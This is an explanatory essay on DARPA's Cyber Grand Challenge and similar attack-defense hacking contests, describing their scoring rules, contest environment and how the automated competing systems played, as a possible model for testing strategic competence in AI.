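# Live attack-defense cyber competitions as a model for testing strategic competence in AI

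## What is an attack-defense competition, and what might it measure?

Capture the flag is a computer-security competition in which entrants score by breaking into software that the organisers have prepared. The organisers hide a flag, which is a secret string of text, inside a program or on a server, and entrants prove they broke in by producing it. DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, has hosted a well-known capture-the-flag contest since 1996. Many others now take place online and in person. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, drew on a dataset of 879 contests.

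Most of these events use a format that players call Jeopardy, in which each task stands alone. A task might be to decode a file or exploit a faulty web page. The entrant submits the flag, and a program checks it against the correct string and awards the points without a judge. Teams work on separate copies of each server, so a strong team can't disrupt a weak one that is still working through the easy tasks.

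### The attack-defense form

In an attack-defense competition, every entrant runs the same set of services, must keep them working, and may attack the other entrants' copies. A service is a piece of software, such as a mail server, and the organisers make sure that each one contains at least one flaw. All copies start out identical, so a flaw an entrant finds in its own copy is also in everyone else's. The entrant can use the discovery to repair its own service, to break into the others, or both, but its time is limited. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, this was the earliest form of capture the flag and grew out of war games in military and hacker circles. It is harder to run than the Jeopardy format and rarer at public events.

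The competition is played in rounds. In *A New Order for a New Era*, Order of the Overflow's set of rules for the DEF CON contest, the organisers place new flags in every service at the start of each round. An attack that works once can therefore earn points every round until the victim fixes the vulnerability.

The easiest way to close a security hole is to switch the service off. Most organisers discourage this by testing every service in each round, and a team loses points if its service doesn't work. However, Order of the Overflow (2021) ran that year's DEF CON final without scoring uptime. A team earned a defense point whenever an attack on a service succeeded against another team's copy but not against its own.

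Attack-defense competitions have a known weakness when the entrants differ greatly in skill. A very strong team can take over servers early and make them almost impossible to attack, which settles the contest quickly and may leave other teams without a single successful attack. How well a team appears to do therefore depends partly on its opponents.

### One service through one round

The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between computer programs that the US defense research agency DARPA held in 2016, followed this pattern with some changes. DARPA's spectator guide, *World’s First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, describes an automated referee through which all attacks had to pass.

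Suppose the service is a small mail server and seven contestants each run a copy. Contestant A has found a flaw in it. In the previous round, A sent the referee a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes a program misbehave in a way the organisers' machines can confirm, and named contestant B as the target.

The new round lasts at least four minutes. The referee sends a stream of ordinary requests to all seven copies and checks whether each reply is correct. It also mixes A's attack into the stream for B's copy. B can see the traffic but not where it comes from, so B has to identify the attack by its contents alone.

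The referee counts an attack as successful if it crashes the program in a controlled way, so that two places in the processor hold values that attacker and referee agreed on beforehand. An attack also succeeds if it reads out four bytes from a block of secret data that changes every time the program starts. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the scoring, explains that the controlled crash represented taking over a machine remotely and the leaked bytes represented stealing a secret.

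When the round ends, the referee determines how well each copy of the mail server served its ordinary users, whether any rival broke it, and how many rivals' copies its owner broke. On these results, A gains and B loses.

B now has the attack in its traffic records. It can try to send the same input to A, whose copy may still have the flaw. B can also write a repaired replacement, but according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), if B submits it in one round, B's mail server is down and scores nothing for the whole of the next round, and the replacement goes live in the round after that. While the service is down, the other contestants can download the replacement and study it.

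Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which ran a contest for human teams in the same format that year, worked through an example. One team uploads an unreliable attack in round 16, and from round 17 the referee launches it ten times a round. The victim notices the noise, confirms the flaw and uploads a repair in round 20. The victim's service fails every check in round 21 and passes again in round 22. A third team, already working on its own repair, sees that the victim's version is smaller and faster and adopts it.

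### Two contests between machines

The entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA's programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, says that more than 100 teams started, and 28 of them took part in a 24-hour qualifier on 3 June 2015. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) compares the qualifier to a Jeopardy event because the systems handled only software from the organisers. Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archived record of the final, lists 96 rounds and start and end times about nine hours and thirteen minutes apart, so the "nearly twelve hours" on DARPA's page looks like a mistake. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) forbade human help with any of the reasoning, including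 analysing programs and writing repairs, and the penalty was disqualification.

The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, began with a first set of rules on 9 August 2023, according to the change log in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). The entrants were again cyber reasoning systems, but they could now use large language models, AI that produces text and computer code, to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. A semifinal at DEF CON in 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, reports that the final ran for around 143 hours without human intervention, and that the teams could not touch their systems during it. It dates the final to August 2025, when DARPA named the winner, but the scored round had started by 2 July, when Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, published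 the post *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025).

Only the Cyber Grand Challenge let systems attack one another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, according to the finalist lkmidas (2025), each team's system processed tasks sent by the organisers' interface, with no channel between systems. The organisers checked every team's repairs against the proofs of vulnerability from all seven teams, so one team's discovery could cause another team's repair to fail. But no system could choose a rival to attack, study a rival's repair or respond to a rival's move during play.

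### What a score might measure

DARPA set up both contests to advance the automatic defense of software. Its 2014 rules for the Cyber Grand Challenge list five abilities that the final would assess: analysing programs, repairing them, proving flaws in rivals' copies, keeping services running, and filtering network traffic. The list does not include outguessing rivals, but Price and colleagues remark that a given approach's score is harder to predict in the final than in the qualifier, because so much of it depended on what the other contestants did.

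Because of that dependence, such a contest might also measure strategic competence, the ability to reach goals when the outcome also depends on what other goal-directed agents do. Someone haggling over a used car needs this ability. Knowing what the car is worth helps, but the right offer also depends on how badly the seller wants to sell and what the seller thinks of the buyer. Haggling is also a mixed-motive situation, one in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Both want a sale, but they disagree about the price. When seven systems compete for three cash prizes, the competitors' interests overlap much less.

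An adapting opponent changes what it does in response to what it has seen the other side do. A tennis player who notices a weak backhand and starts serving to it is adapting. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a system would be adapting if it repaired its mail server because a rival had just broken into it, but not if it replaced every service on its own timetable regardless of what happened. The rules allowed systems to adapt, but only the record of play can show how much they did.

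A fixed test, by contrast, is a set of tasks that stay the same whatever the test-taker does, as in a written driving exam. Jeopardy events are close to this, although some organisers lower a task's value as more teams solve it, so other entrants can affect a team's points but not the task itself.

The remaining terms concern how performance is judged. A success criterion is the rule for deciding whether a contestant has achieved something. If a machine can apply the rule without human judgement, it is an automatic check, like a cash machine checking whether a customer has typed the correct PIN.

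A contest score is useful beyond the contest only if it reflects an ability that matters elsewhere. A system might finish first in an attack-defense final because it anticipated its rivals well, because it analysed programs faster than they did, or because its builders understood the scoring rules better, and the final ranking would be the same in each case. The score's usefulness also depends on where someone wants to apply it. For a company that wants to protect its software, that means real programs and real intruders. For someone interested in strategic competence, it means situations that may have nothing to do with software, such as a negotiation or a market, where the only thing in common with the contest is that other agents are pursuing their own goals.

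### Opponents, consequences and a rule for success

A contest may supply opponents who respond, consequences for the score, and a clear rule for who succeeded. These features can occur separately, but the Cyber Grand Challenge combined all three, which makes it easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

Jeopardy competitions lack opponents who respond, so a team can do very well without thinking about what the other teams will do next. They do have a clear rule, because a flag is either right or wrong, and they have consequences, because points decide the winner.

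A match can have an opponent and rules but no consequences for playing badly. Before the 2016 final, DARPA offered the finalists practice matches against a "sparring partner" and assured them that imperfect play would not count against them. DARPA was answering a question about a system whose builders were deliberately corrupting its memory and shutting down parts of it during the matches to see whether it could survive. Its practice results would have been a badly misleading measure of its ability. Within a scored contest, consequences also attach to particular choices. Because a repair meant a round of downtime, contestants had a reason to ask whether it was worth making, which they would hardly have needed to ask if they could make repairs without downtime.

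A school debate has no sharp rule for deciding the winner. The speakers respond to each other and a trophy may be at stake, but the result depends on the opinion of judges, who can disagree. Some capture-the-flag events also have a jury mark open-ended answers. Price and colleagues ruled this out for the Cyber Grand Challenge from the start. They wanted no "expert judgment" in the scoring, if only because the systems would submit far more than people could mark by hand. DARPA would use expert judgement only to break a tie for a prize, and only if discarding the points one round at a time, starting with the last round, had failed to break it.

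## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge turn attack and defense into a score?

The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge had to turn several hours of play into one score for each of seven systems. They published the scoring rule more than two years before the final, knowing that teams would design their systems to earn points under it. Price and colleagues worked from the maxim "you get what you measure" and had four aims in choosing what to measure.

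Fairness meant that the score should not favour one technique over another. The organisers could penalise a repaired program for using too much memory, for instance, but not for how a system had found or fixed the flaw. Resistance to collusion meant that teams should gain nothing by secretly helping each other or by studying the scoring rule instead of the software. The organisers wanted real-world relevance, so they imitated the pressures that stop companies from adopting security products, such as the slowdown these products often cause. Every measurement also had to be automatic.

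The competition's designers tested drafts of the scoring rule by imagining teams with extreme strategies, such as only attacking, only defending, or doing nothing. When such a team could score well without advancing the defense of software, they changed the rule.

### The formula for the final

In the final, each contestant received a score for each service in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

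- Availability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the contestant's copy still does its job.
- Security is 1 if any rival broke the contestant's copy in that round, and 2 otherwise.
- Evaluation is 1 + x/(N − 1), where N is the number of contestants and x is the number of rivals whose copies the contestant broke.

A contestant's total was the sum of its scores for every service in every round. The highest possible score for one service in one round was 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. DARPA ran at most 30 services at a time, so a perfect round was worth up to 120 points, or 12,000 on the scoreboard, where all scores were multiplied by 100.

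Price and colleagues multiplied the terms to signal that all of them mattered equally and that excelling at one would not be enough to win. Availability is the only term that can fall to zero, and the contest needed it because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. If the organisers had added the terms, a contestant could have replaced its mail server with an empty program and kept its security points. Because they multiplied them, that contestant would score zero for the service, no matter how many rivals it successfully attacked.

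Multiplication also made the value of an attack depend on the attacker's defense. With seven contestants, breaking one rival raised evaluation by 1/6. For an attacker whose own copy of the service worked perfectly, that was worth a third of a point if no rival had broken that copy, and a sixth if one had. The victim lost more than the attacker gained, because one successful attack halved its score for that service. A second attacker in the same round also raised its evaluation by 1/6 but did not lower the victim's score further.

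A round with three contestants shows how the terms combine. Each contestant now has two rivals, and all three run the mail server.

- A has already installed a repair, which works slightly less well than it should, so its availability is 0.95. No rival breaks A's copy, and A breaks B's. A scores 0.95 × 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 2.85.
- B still runs the original. It works perfectly, but A has broken it and B has broken nobody. B scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.
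- C is installing a replacement, so its service is down. C scores 0.

If C had done nothing and neither A nor B had broken its copy, it would have scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, even if the copy had been full of flaws. The security score therefore depends partly on how well the rivals attack.

### Measuring whether a service still works

Availability has two parts, functionality and performance, and the organisers used whichever was lower.

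The organisers measured functionality by counting how many tests a replacement service passed. The programmer who wrote the original service also wrote a generator that could produce thousands of test requests, each with the logic for deciding whether the reply was correct. To separate the better teams more clearly, the organisers converted the count into a score that fell faster than the share of passed tests.

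Performance measured how much extra time, memory and disk space a replacement needed. DARPA's guide for contestants, *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, explains the arithmetic. Extra execution time is the total processor time the replacement needs for all the tests, divided by the total for a reference version, minus 1, so a result of 0.08 means 8% more time. Extra memory is calculated similarly, using the average of the ratios for the program's peak memory use and for how often it needed new pages of memory set up.

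Only the worst of these overheads counted, and file size counted at a quarter of its value. A replacement could use up to 5% more time or memory, or be up to 20% larger, without losing points. Suppose a repair makes a program 3% slower, use 4% more memory and take up 30% more space. The file size counts as 7.5%, which exceeds the 5% allowance, so the contestant loses points for file size alone. Price and colleagues took the 5% from an industry standard for security products that companies would readily adopt, citing the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defenses.

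Accounts differ on which version of a program the organisers compared each replacement with. Price and colleagues describe a comparison with the original, but according to DARPA's documents from the time, the organisers used a version that a human expert had already repaired. When a competitor complained that the limits were too severe, DARPA answered that the expert's version proved a successful defense was possible, and that the contest was meant to measure machines against human experts.

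The complaint had some basis. The services were far smaller than most real network software, and some used so little memory that one extra page could push availability to zero. The organisers had tried to reduce this effect by padding every service with an embedded PDF file and a calculation that ran over it. The services didn't need either to work, so teams could delete both and use the freed memory and processing time for general-purpose defenses, which the limits were partly meant to discourage.

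### What counted as breaking a service

DARPA chose to count effects that the organisers' instruments could detect rather than define a software flaw. In the final, the two qualifying effects were a controlled crash and the leak of four secret bytes.

For a crash to count, the attack had to set the processor's instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, to one of the two numbers agreed with the referee, and the program had to crash at that address. At that moment, the other number had to be in one of the processor's general-purpose registers, which are small stores for data in use. An accidental crash would almost never produce both values. The organisers accepted the crash as a stand-in for a takeover because an attacker who can set the instruction pointer at will can usually run its own code.

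For the leak, the secret data filled a page of memory at a fixed address inside every service, according to *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, DARPA's guide for the programmers who supplied the services. The attacker knew where the secret was but had to find a flaw that made the program send back memory it should have kept private. Guessing blindly was unlikely to work, because four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values.

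A contestant could launch an attack up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a service and needed only one success to score, so even unreliable attacks were valuable. If an attack works one time in five and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The scoring rule did not penalize failed attacks, so it gave contestants no reason to hold back.

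### The price of a repair

Repairs carried a larger penalty, because each one took the service offline for a round. DARPA blocked both attacks and ordinary requests to the service during that round. The same penalty applied when a contestant installed or changed a network filter, a set of rules for blocking or altering traffic before it reached the service. There was no penalty for submitting an identical copy of what was already running.

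Price and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. They wanted to discourage teams from using constant replacement as a defense, because real organisations rarely tolerate downtime. They also wanted to give rivals time to examine the replacement for flaws that the repair had missed or introduced. DARPA called this consensus evaluation, and its FAQ cites Shannon's maxim, the cryptographic principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system. A repair that worked only because nobody had seen it would be at risk once it went live.

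Contestants therefore had to calculate whether a repair would raise their score. DARPA promised to schedule every service for at least ten rounds. Suppose a service has ten rounds left, the contestant never successfully attacks anyone through it, and a repair would work perfectly. Installing the repair earns 0 points in one round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. Leaving the original in place earns 20, minus one point for every round in which a rival breaks it. The repair gives the higher total only if rivals would otherwise break the service in at least three of the ten rounds.

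If a rival is already breaking the service every round and will continue, repairing it still earns 18 points, while leaving it alone earns 10. If no rival ever finds the flaw, repairing it loses 2 points. A contestant therefore had to estimate whether its rivals could exploit the flaw, or wait until one of them did.

Waiting to replace a new service left it exposed for longer, since rivals could attack it from its second round. Even the earliest possible replacement was down in the third round and went live in the fourth. A competitor that found a working attack during the service's first round could therefore earn points against all six rivals before any of them had a repair in place.

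### The qualifier, where leaving a flaw alone scored zero

The 2015 qualifier multiplied the same three terms, but a system that did nothing scored zero. Lunge Technology, which keeps the archive, records that teams received 131 programs to analyse and repair. For each program, a system could return one replacement and one proof of vulnerability. DARPA excluded a handful of programs from the ranking as purely diagnostic, and published an encrypted list of them beforehand so it could later prove it had not chosen them after seeing the results.

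The main difference was the use of reference attacks, which are attacks supplied by the organisers, as opposed to ones found by a rival. Each program's author had to provide an attack for every flaw they planted. The organisers ran these against every replacement and calculated security as follows:

- Security is 0 if the replacement stopped none of the reference attacks.
- Otherwise, security is 1 + (R + C)/2. R is the share of reference attacks that the replacement stopped. C is 1 if it also withstood every attack submitted by the contestants, and 0 if any of those broke it.

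Suppose a program has two reference attacks. If a replacement stops one of them but a contestant's attack breaks it, its security term is 1 + (0.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25. A replacement that stops every attack gets 2. The other entrants could therefore change the security term by at most half a point. The organisers set this limit partly because anyone could have registered sham teams to submit attacks that a partner knew how to block.

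The other terms were simpler or more generous than in the final. Evaluation was 2 if the contestant's proof worked against the original program and 1 if it didn't. A proof only had to cause a crash typical of corrupted memory, with no values agreed in advance. The allowance was 10% for extra time and memory and 40% for file size. Beyond that, the performance score fell, reaching zero at 100% overhead.

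Price and colleagues calculated what four strategies would score per service under each rule. The figures below assume that every repair and attack works perfectly and that repairs cause no slowdown. The figures for the final also assume a single opponent that does nothing, and they leave out the round of downtime.

| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
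| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifier, a team had to repair programs to score any points. In the final, if the opponent never attacked, a team that only defended would do slightly worse than one that did nothing, because it would give up a round for each repair.

The organisers dropped reference attacks from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their replacement programs as rivals attacked them, so a fixed attack written for the original program was unlikely to work after the first round. Price and colleagues acknowledge that, without reference attacks, a team's decision to defend a service might depend on whether the team believed a competitor could break it. They later thought keeping the attacks might have given teams more reason to defend and shown more clearly how well their systems could repair software.

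The qualifier's scoring rule measured repair better than the final's, because every replacement faced the same reference attacks and most of the security term didn't depend on who else had entered. The final's rule gave contestants a reason to form expectations about each other, which a test of strategic competence needs. But the formula doesn't show whether a system formed such expectations or followed a fixed schedule.

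### The arena

The services ran on DECREE, short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, an operating system built for the contest. DARPA (2014) described it as an open-source extension of Linux, "incompatible with any other software in the world". The incompatibility was partly for safety, as DECREE was meant for small, isolated test programs. It also kept competing systems from relying on prior knowledge, such as a stored description of how ordinary mail servers work. The services' authors had invented their own communication formats, so a system had to analyse each program to learn how it communicated.

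DECREE was also very simple. The list of functions DARPA published in 2014 has only seven entries, which let a program stop, obtain memory, release memory, wait for data, get random numbers, receive data and send data. A service could not open its own network connections. Every new connection started a fresh copy of the program, so one test request could not leave any data in the service for the next.

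DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) required an air gap, a physical separation between the contest network and all other networks. Staff had to remove every wireless device from inside the air gap and disconnect every cable that crossed its boundary. After that, no digital media could enter, and data could leave only through a machine called the Air Gap Robot or another one-way transfer. The separation helped contain the attacks and enforce the ban on human assistance.

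According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), teams lost access to their systems at 3 p.m. on the day before the final. They could watch the whole contest from outside the air gap, but only the referees and DARPA's programme manager could cross it. DARPA warned teams that it might enter the disconnected systems in several competitions, only one of which would be the final, and that it would not identify the final to the systems. It also withheld from the systems which team had built each opponent, so a team could not program its system to recognise a particular rival by name.

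### Randomness that the organisers could replay

The contest needed random numbers, for example to fill the secret pages and schedule the test requests. Contestants who could predict these numbers could fake a leak, but the organisers had to be able to reproduce them to rerun a round and check its score. They therefore used pseudorandom generators, programs that compute random-looking numbers entirely from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the numbers.

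DARPA also had to show that it had not picked a seed to suit a favourite. It asked each finalist for a phrase and chose an eighth phrase itself. It ran each phrase, together with the team's name, through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and combined the eight strings into one seed. Changing any phrase would have changed the seed, so no team could control it alone. DARPA published a hash based on its own phrase a week before the finalists' deadline, so it could not switch to another phrase after reading theirs. It kept the phrase secret until after the final. DARPA used the same technique for the scoring formula and the schedule of services, printing a hash of each in its event plan.

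According to Price and colleagues, the aim was for a round rerun with the same inputs to produce the same scores. Reusing a seed reproduces the random numbers, but measurements can still vary because the same program can take slightly different amounts of time on the same computer. DARPA built a sensor that counted processor time only while the service's own code was running, not while the operating system was. It also gave contestants a simpler tool to make their own estimates. In 100 test runs, the tool's estimates of extra execution time differed from the official figures by 0.5% on average, which is small compared with an allowance of 5% or 10%. The difference was much larger for a program that spent most of its time calling on the operating system.

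DARPA refused to release the official measuring code, saying it could not guarantee the code's integrity once competitors had reverse-engineered it. Teams could instead submit programs at practice events and see how they scored. Price and colleagues came to regret the secrecy. It was partly meant to stop teams from gaming the measurements, but it left so much ambiguity that some teams modelled the performance score incorrectly. A team that lost points this way may still have made good repairs.

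Even the basic formula was hard to find. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll complained that the broadcast of the final had shown two contradictory versions and that the only printed one was a small graphic in the spectator brochure. But DARPA's FAQ had included the formula since March 2014, in the answer to question 58 of a list that grew to 186 questions.

### The trouble with wall-clock time

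The organisers had the most difficulty measuring wall-clock time, the time between a request and its reply. Processor time had been enough in the qualifier, but in the final, contestants could also install network filters, which ran on a separate machine. The organisers expected teams to shift work onto that machine, where it would not count towards the service's processor time, so they added wall-clock time to the performance score to measure the resulting delay.

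Wall-clock time includes incidental delays, such as the operating system pausing one program to run another or a small lag on the network. For a service that finishes almost at once, such a delay can be a large share of the total, so two otherwise identical sessions could give very different results. The organisers tried counting processor cycles on the filter machine instead, but under Linux these counts also varied widely. They obtained repeatable wall-clock times only after moving all of the contest's infrastructure to another operating system, FreeBSD, and carefully tuning its core settings. They could make the move because DARPA treated DECREE as a specification that could be implemented on different operating systems.

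Teams did not shift work in the way the organisers had feared. Most avoided filters, some because they could not predict how the delay would affect their scores. Price and colleagues advise against using wall-clock time as a metric in later contests.

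## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge systems play against each other?

Mayhem, built by the team ForAllSecure, won the final with 270,042 points over 96 rounds. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second with 262,036, and Mechanical Phish, or Mechaphish, from the team Shellphish, came third with 254,452. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that machines could defend software quickly and at scale (DARPA, 2016).

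A perfect system would have earned 568,800 points, more than twice the winner's total. The contestants earned most of their points by running services that nobody broke. Price and colleagues report that contestants proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable.

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how Mechanical Phish worked and performed, and counts the attacks in the published data. In the table, a successful attack means breaking one rival's copy of one service in one round.

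| System (team) | Points | Successful attacks | Services it broke | Services on which rivals broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
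| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke the most services and had the fewest of its own broken by rivals, yet it finished third. A successful attack was worth at most about 33 points on the scoreboard, so its 402 attacks earned at most 13,400. Team Shellphish, which built the system, estimates that it lost around 17,000 points to downtime. It had submitted 107 replacements for its services, whereas Mayhem, the winner, repaired only ten services.

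### A system that did nothing

In 2017, the blogger who had complained about the hard-to-find scoring formula used DARPA's published data to calculate how a system would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing. It would have received 200 scoreboard points for each service in each round, or 100 if any contestant had broken a rival's copy of that service that round. Its total would have been 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

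Team Shellphish made a similar calculation and got a score of 255,678, which would also have placed third. Its calculation was slightly harsher because it assumed that once anyone had broken a service, the idle system's copy would stay broken for as long as the service was in play.

The blogger cautioned that the calculation relied on the organisers' scoring of every round, which the blogger had not been able to fully audit, and that some attacks might have failed only because every rival had already repaired the service. Those attacks would have worked on an idle system. Team Shellphish doubts there were many of these, because Mayhem left most of its services unrepaired and so gave attackers a target. Both calculations also leave the other teams' totals unchanged, although an idle system would have been easy to attack and would have given its attackers some extra points.

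By the same arithmetic, if all seven systems had done nothing, each would have scored 284,400, more than the winner did. A successful attack took more points from the victim than it gave the attacker, so attacks lowered the combined score. No team could profit from a higher score for everyone, because the prizes depended on rank.

The blogger still thought the design was sound. Without reference attacks, only contestants that could both repair a flaw and prove it could score consistently well, and the organisers wanted to encourage that combination. On this view, the idle system did well because the seven real ones were immature, and its advantage would shrink as they improved. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* also declined to blame DARPA, since the outcome depended on the scores the teams happened to achieve and would have been hard to foresee. That is fair to the organisers,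 but the totals are still a problematic measure of skill, because a system that couldn't repair anything would have outranked five that could.

Mayhem came close to testing the idle strategy in practice. It was taking too long to receive data, made its last successful attack in round 49, and did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. This lowered its score very little. The published round scores, which number the rounds from 0, show that Mayhem built nearly all of its lead over the hypothetical idle system between rounds 7 and 27. From round 38 to the end, it scored about 400 points less than the idle system would have. Xandra kept playing through those 58 rounds and gained only 823 points on Mayhem.

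### Tricks prepared in advance

The rules banned human help during the final, so each system followed instructions its builders had written beforehand. A system could still adapt if those instructions made its next move depend on what a rival had just done. Most of the behaviour that Price and colleagues found striking did not depend on rivals' recent moves.

One system added a decoy to most of its replacement programs. The decoy was an easily found and exploited buffer overflow, a common flaw in which input spills past the memory set aside for it. But the program checked what kind of processor it was running on, and on the contest's hardware it never reached the flawed code. Several rivals built attacks that worked in their own analysis tools but failed in the game. *CGC Wrapup Video* (Wiens, 2017), a post on the security mailing list Dailydave, identifies the system as Rubeus and reports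 that teams fell for the decoy several times. Rubeus's designers had planned the decoy before the contest. It worked because rival systems could respond to a new replacement by studying and attacking it.

Mechanical Phish's replacements contained other traps. They copied secret data to an output that no attacker could see, so that a rival's system might mistake this for a leak. They also contained code that made QEMU, a program many analysts use to imitate a computer, hang forever when it tried to take the square root of a malformed number. The same code also broke the organisers' live visualisation of the final. Shellphish had built these traps before play began.

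Several teams put back doors in their replacement programs, in case a rival copied one instead of writing its own. Mechanical Phish's back door sent one of 524,288 possible challenges and opened only if it received a number whose hash matched. Shellphish had worked out all the answers in advance, while a rival would have had ten seconds to find one. No contestant redeployed a rival's replacement containing a back door during the final, so no back door was used. The organisers had expected back doors to discourage copying, but it is unclear from the record whether that is why nobody copied.

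One team's attacks read the secret bytes, scored, and then trapped the victim's program in an endless loop. The loop was part of the attack and did not depend on how the victim behaved. It used up processor time on the victim's machine and could slow its other services, which made the cause hard to trace. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points victims lost this way.

Mechanical Phish's record suggests that such slowdowns could lose a system many points. After it repaired one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other repaired services dropped sharply for two rounds. It was programmed to withdraw any repair that performed badly, so it withdrew them all and lost points for the downtime. It scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in the next three rounds, when an idle system would have earned 2,900 in each. The system changed its play during the game, but it was reacting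 to a misleading measurement of its own services, not to a rival.

Another system had a standing rule to guess the secret bytes whenever it had no working attack. Any four neighbouring bytes from the 4,096-byte secret page counted, so each guess had about a one in a million chance, and one succeeded. Failed attacks carried no penalty, and they gave the target more traffic to sift through, which could hide real attacks. The rule was apparently faulty, because at least twice the system replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring.

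Teams had also learned in practice events that they could delete the padding in the services, and they did so to offset the overhead of general-purpose defenses. The organisers had compiled most services without the usual speed optimisations, so Shellphish's system optimised them, and its repairs often caused no measurable loss of performance. Shellphish had planned for the system to write repairs aimed at particular flaws but never finished that part, so the system relied on general hardening instead. Its defensive record is therefore weak evidence that it understood the flaws it was protecting against.

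### Where systems did respond to rivals

The clearest adaptation was reusing rivals' attacks, which Wiens says teams did. Each contestant received nearly all the traffic sent to its services, and a well-equipped system could replay it, pick out the inputs that broke the program, and send them to other contestants. Mechanical Phish was supposed to analyse this traffic but covered only the first 15 rounds, because a bug made it download the entire record every minute and the task kept timing out.

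*DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), another discussion on the Dailydave list, describes an exchange in which the defender stopped an attack with a network filter that blocked traffic containing the first bytes of the secret page's address. The whole exchange took less time than very good human players would have needed to produce the attack. The filter may have been a response to the attack, but a system that installed the same filter on a fixed timetable would have left the same record.

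Although rivals could download every replacement, Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that a rival's repair had accidentally introduced. A likely reason comes from Team Shellphish, which considered rivals' replacements too dangerous to analyse thoroughly because they could crash or clog its tools. It knew of no team that took the risk. The decoy in Rubeus existed only in its replacements, though, so some systems must still have analysed them to some extent.

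The systems varied more in how they repaired services. Price and colleagues describe one system that generally repaired a service only after learning that a rival had broken it, which is the kind of adaptation that matters for strategic competence. But the system never changed that service again, even when the repair had reduced its availability to zero, because its builders had removed the relevant code at the last minute. Two other systems replaced services whether or not anyone had attacked them, and responded only to measurements of their own software. One replaced all but three services and went back to the original if a replacement performed poorly. The other replaced half of its services and usually responded to poor performance with a new replacement.

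### When to repair

A contestant that immediately patches a service nobody has compromised loses the 2 points the service would have earned during the round it is offline for patching.

If the contestant waits, it loses nothing unless a rival breaks the service. If that happens, it loses 1 point in that round and 2 more in the round when it installs the repair, making 3. Contestants broke 20 of the 82 services in the final, so with that chance of being broken, the expected cost of waiting is

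3 × 20/82 ≈ 0.73 points.

Waiting is therefore better by about 1.27 points per service. The calculation assumes that the contestant detects the attack immediately and submits the repair in the same round. It also assumes that the repair stops all further attacks without reducing availability, and that the contestant gains nothing by attacking rivals through this service. If the contestant were attacking successfully, it would lose more than 2 points for each round offline.

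Detecting the attack late increases the expected loss from waiting, but not by much. Each extra round with the service broken loses another point, which adds 20/82, or about 0.24, to the expected loss. Even with five extra broken rounds, the expected loss from waiting is 1.95 points, slightly less than from repairing in advance.

The chance of being broken matters more. With immediate detection, the two policies lose the same number of points when that chance is two thirds. Before the final, Shellphish assumed it would be about 70%, because that was the share of programs in the qualifier that someone had crashed. At 70%, waiting loses 2.1 points, slightly more than repairing everything, so Shellphish chose to repair everything. The forecast was badly wrong, because the final required a controlled crash or a leak, which is much harder to produce than an ordinary crash. Mechanical Phish found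 exploitable crashes in more than 40 services but produced working attacks for only 15.

The idle system in the blogger's calculation never repaired a service, even after an attack. It lost 259 points to attacks, or about 3.2 per service, before the scoreboard multiplied points by 100. Repairing every service in advance would have lost only 2 points per service, provided that each repair worked perfectly and was in place before the first attack. But Mechanical Phish produced repairs for 78 services and withdrew 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. Tests before the final had suggested that fewer than 2% would fail.

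Team Shellphish recognised that the best policy was to patch a service as soon as a rival exploited it, but considered such attacks too hard to detect. Contestants could see how their programs crashed, but a crash didn't necessarily mean that a rival had scored. Simply replaying the traffic wouldn't reliably show whether one had, because many services behaved unpredictably. The team suspects that Xandra, a rival system, solved this problem, because its opponents exploited its services in fewer rounds than any other system's.

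### A model of attacking, waiting and disclosing

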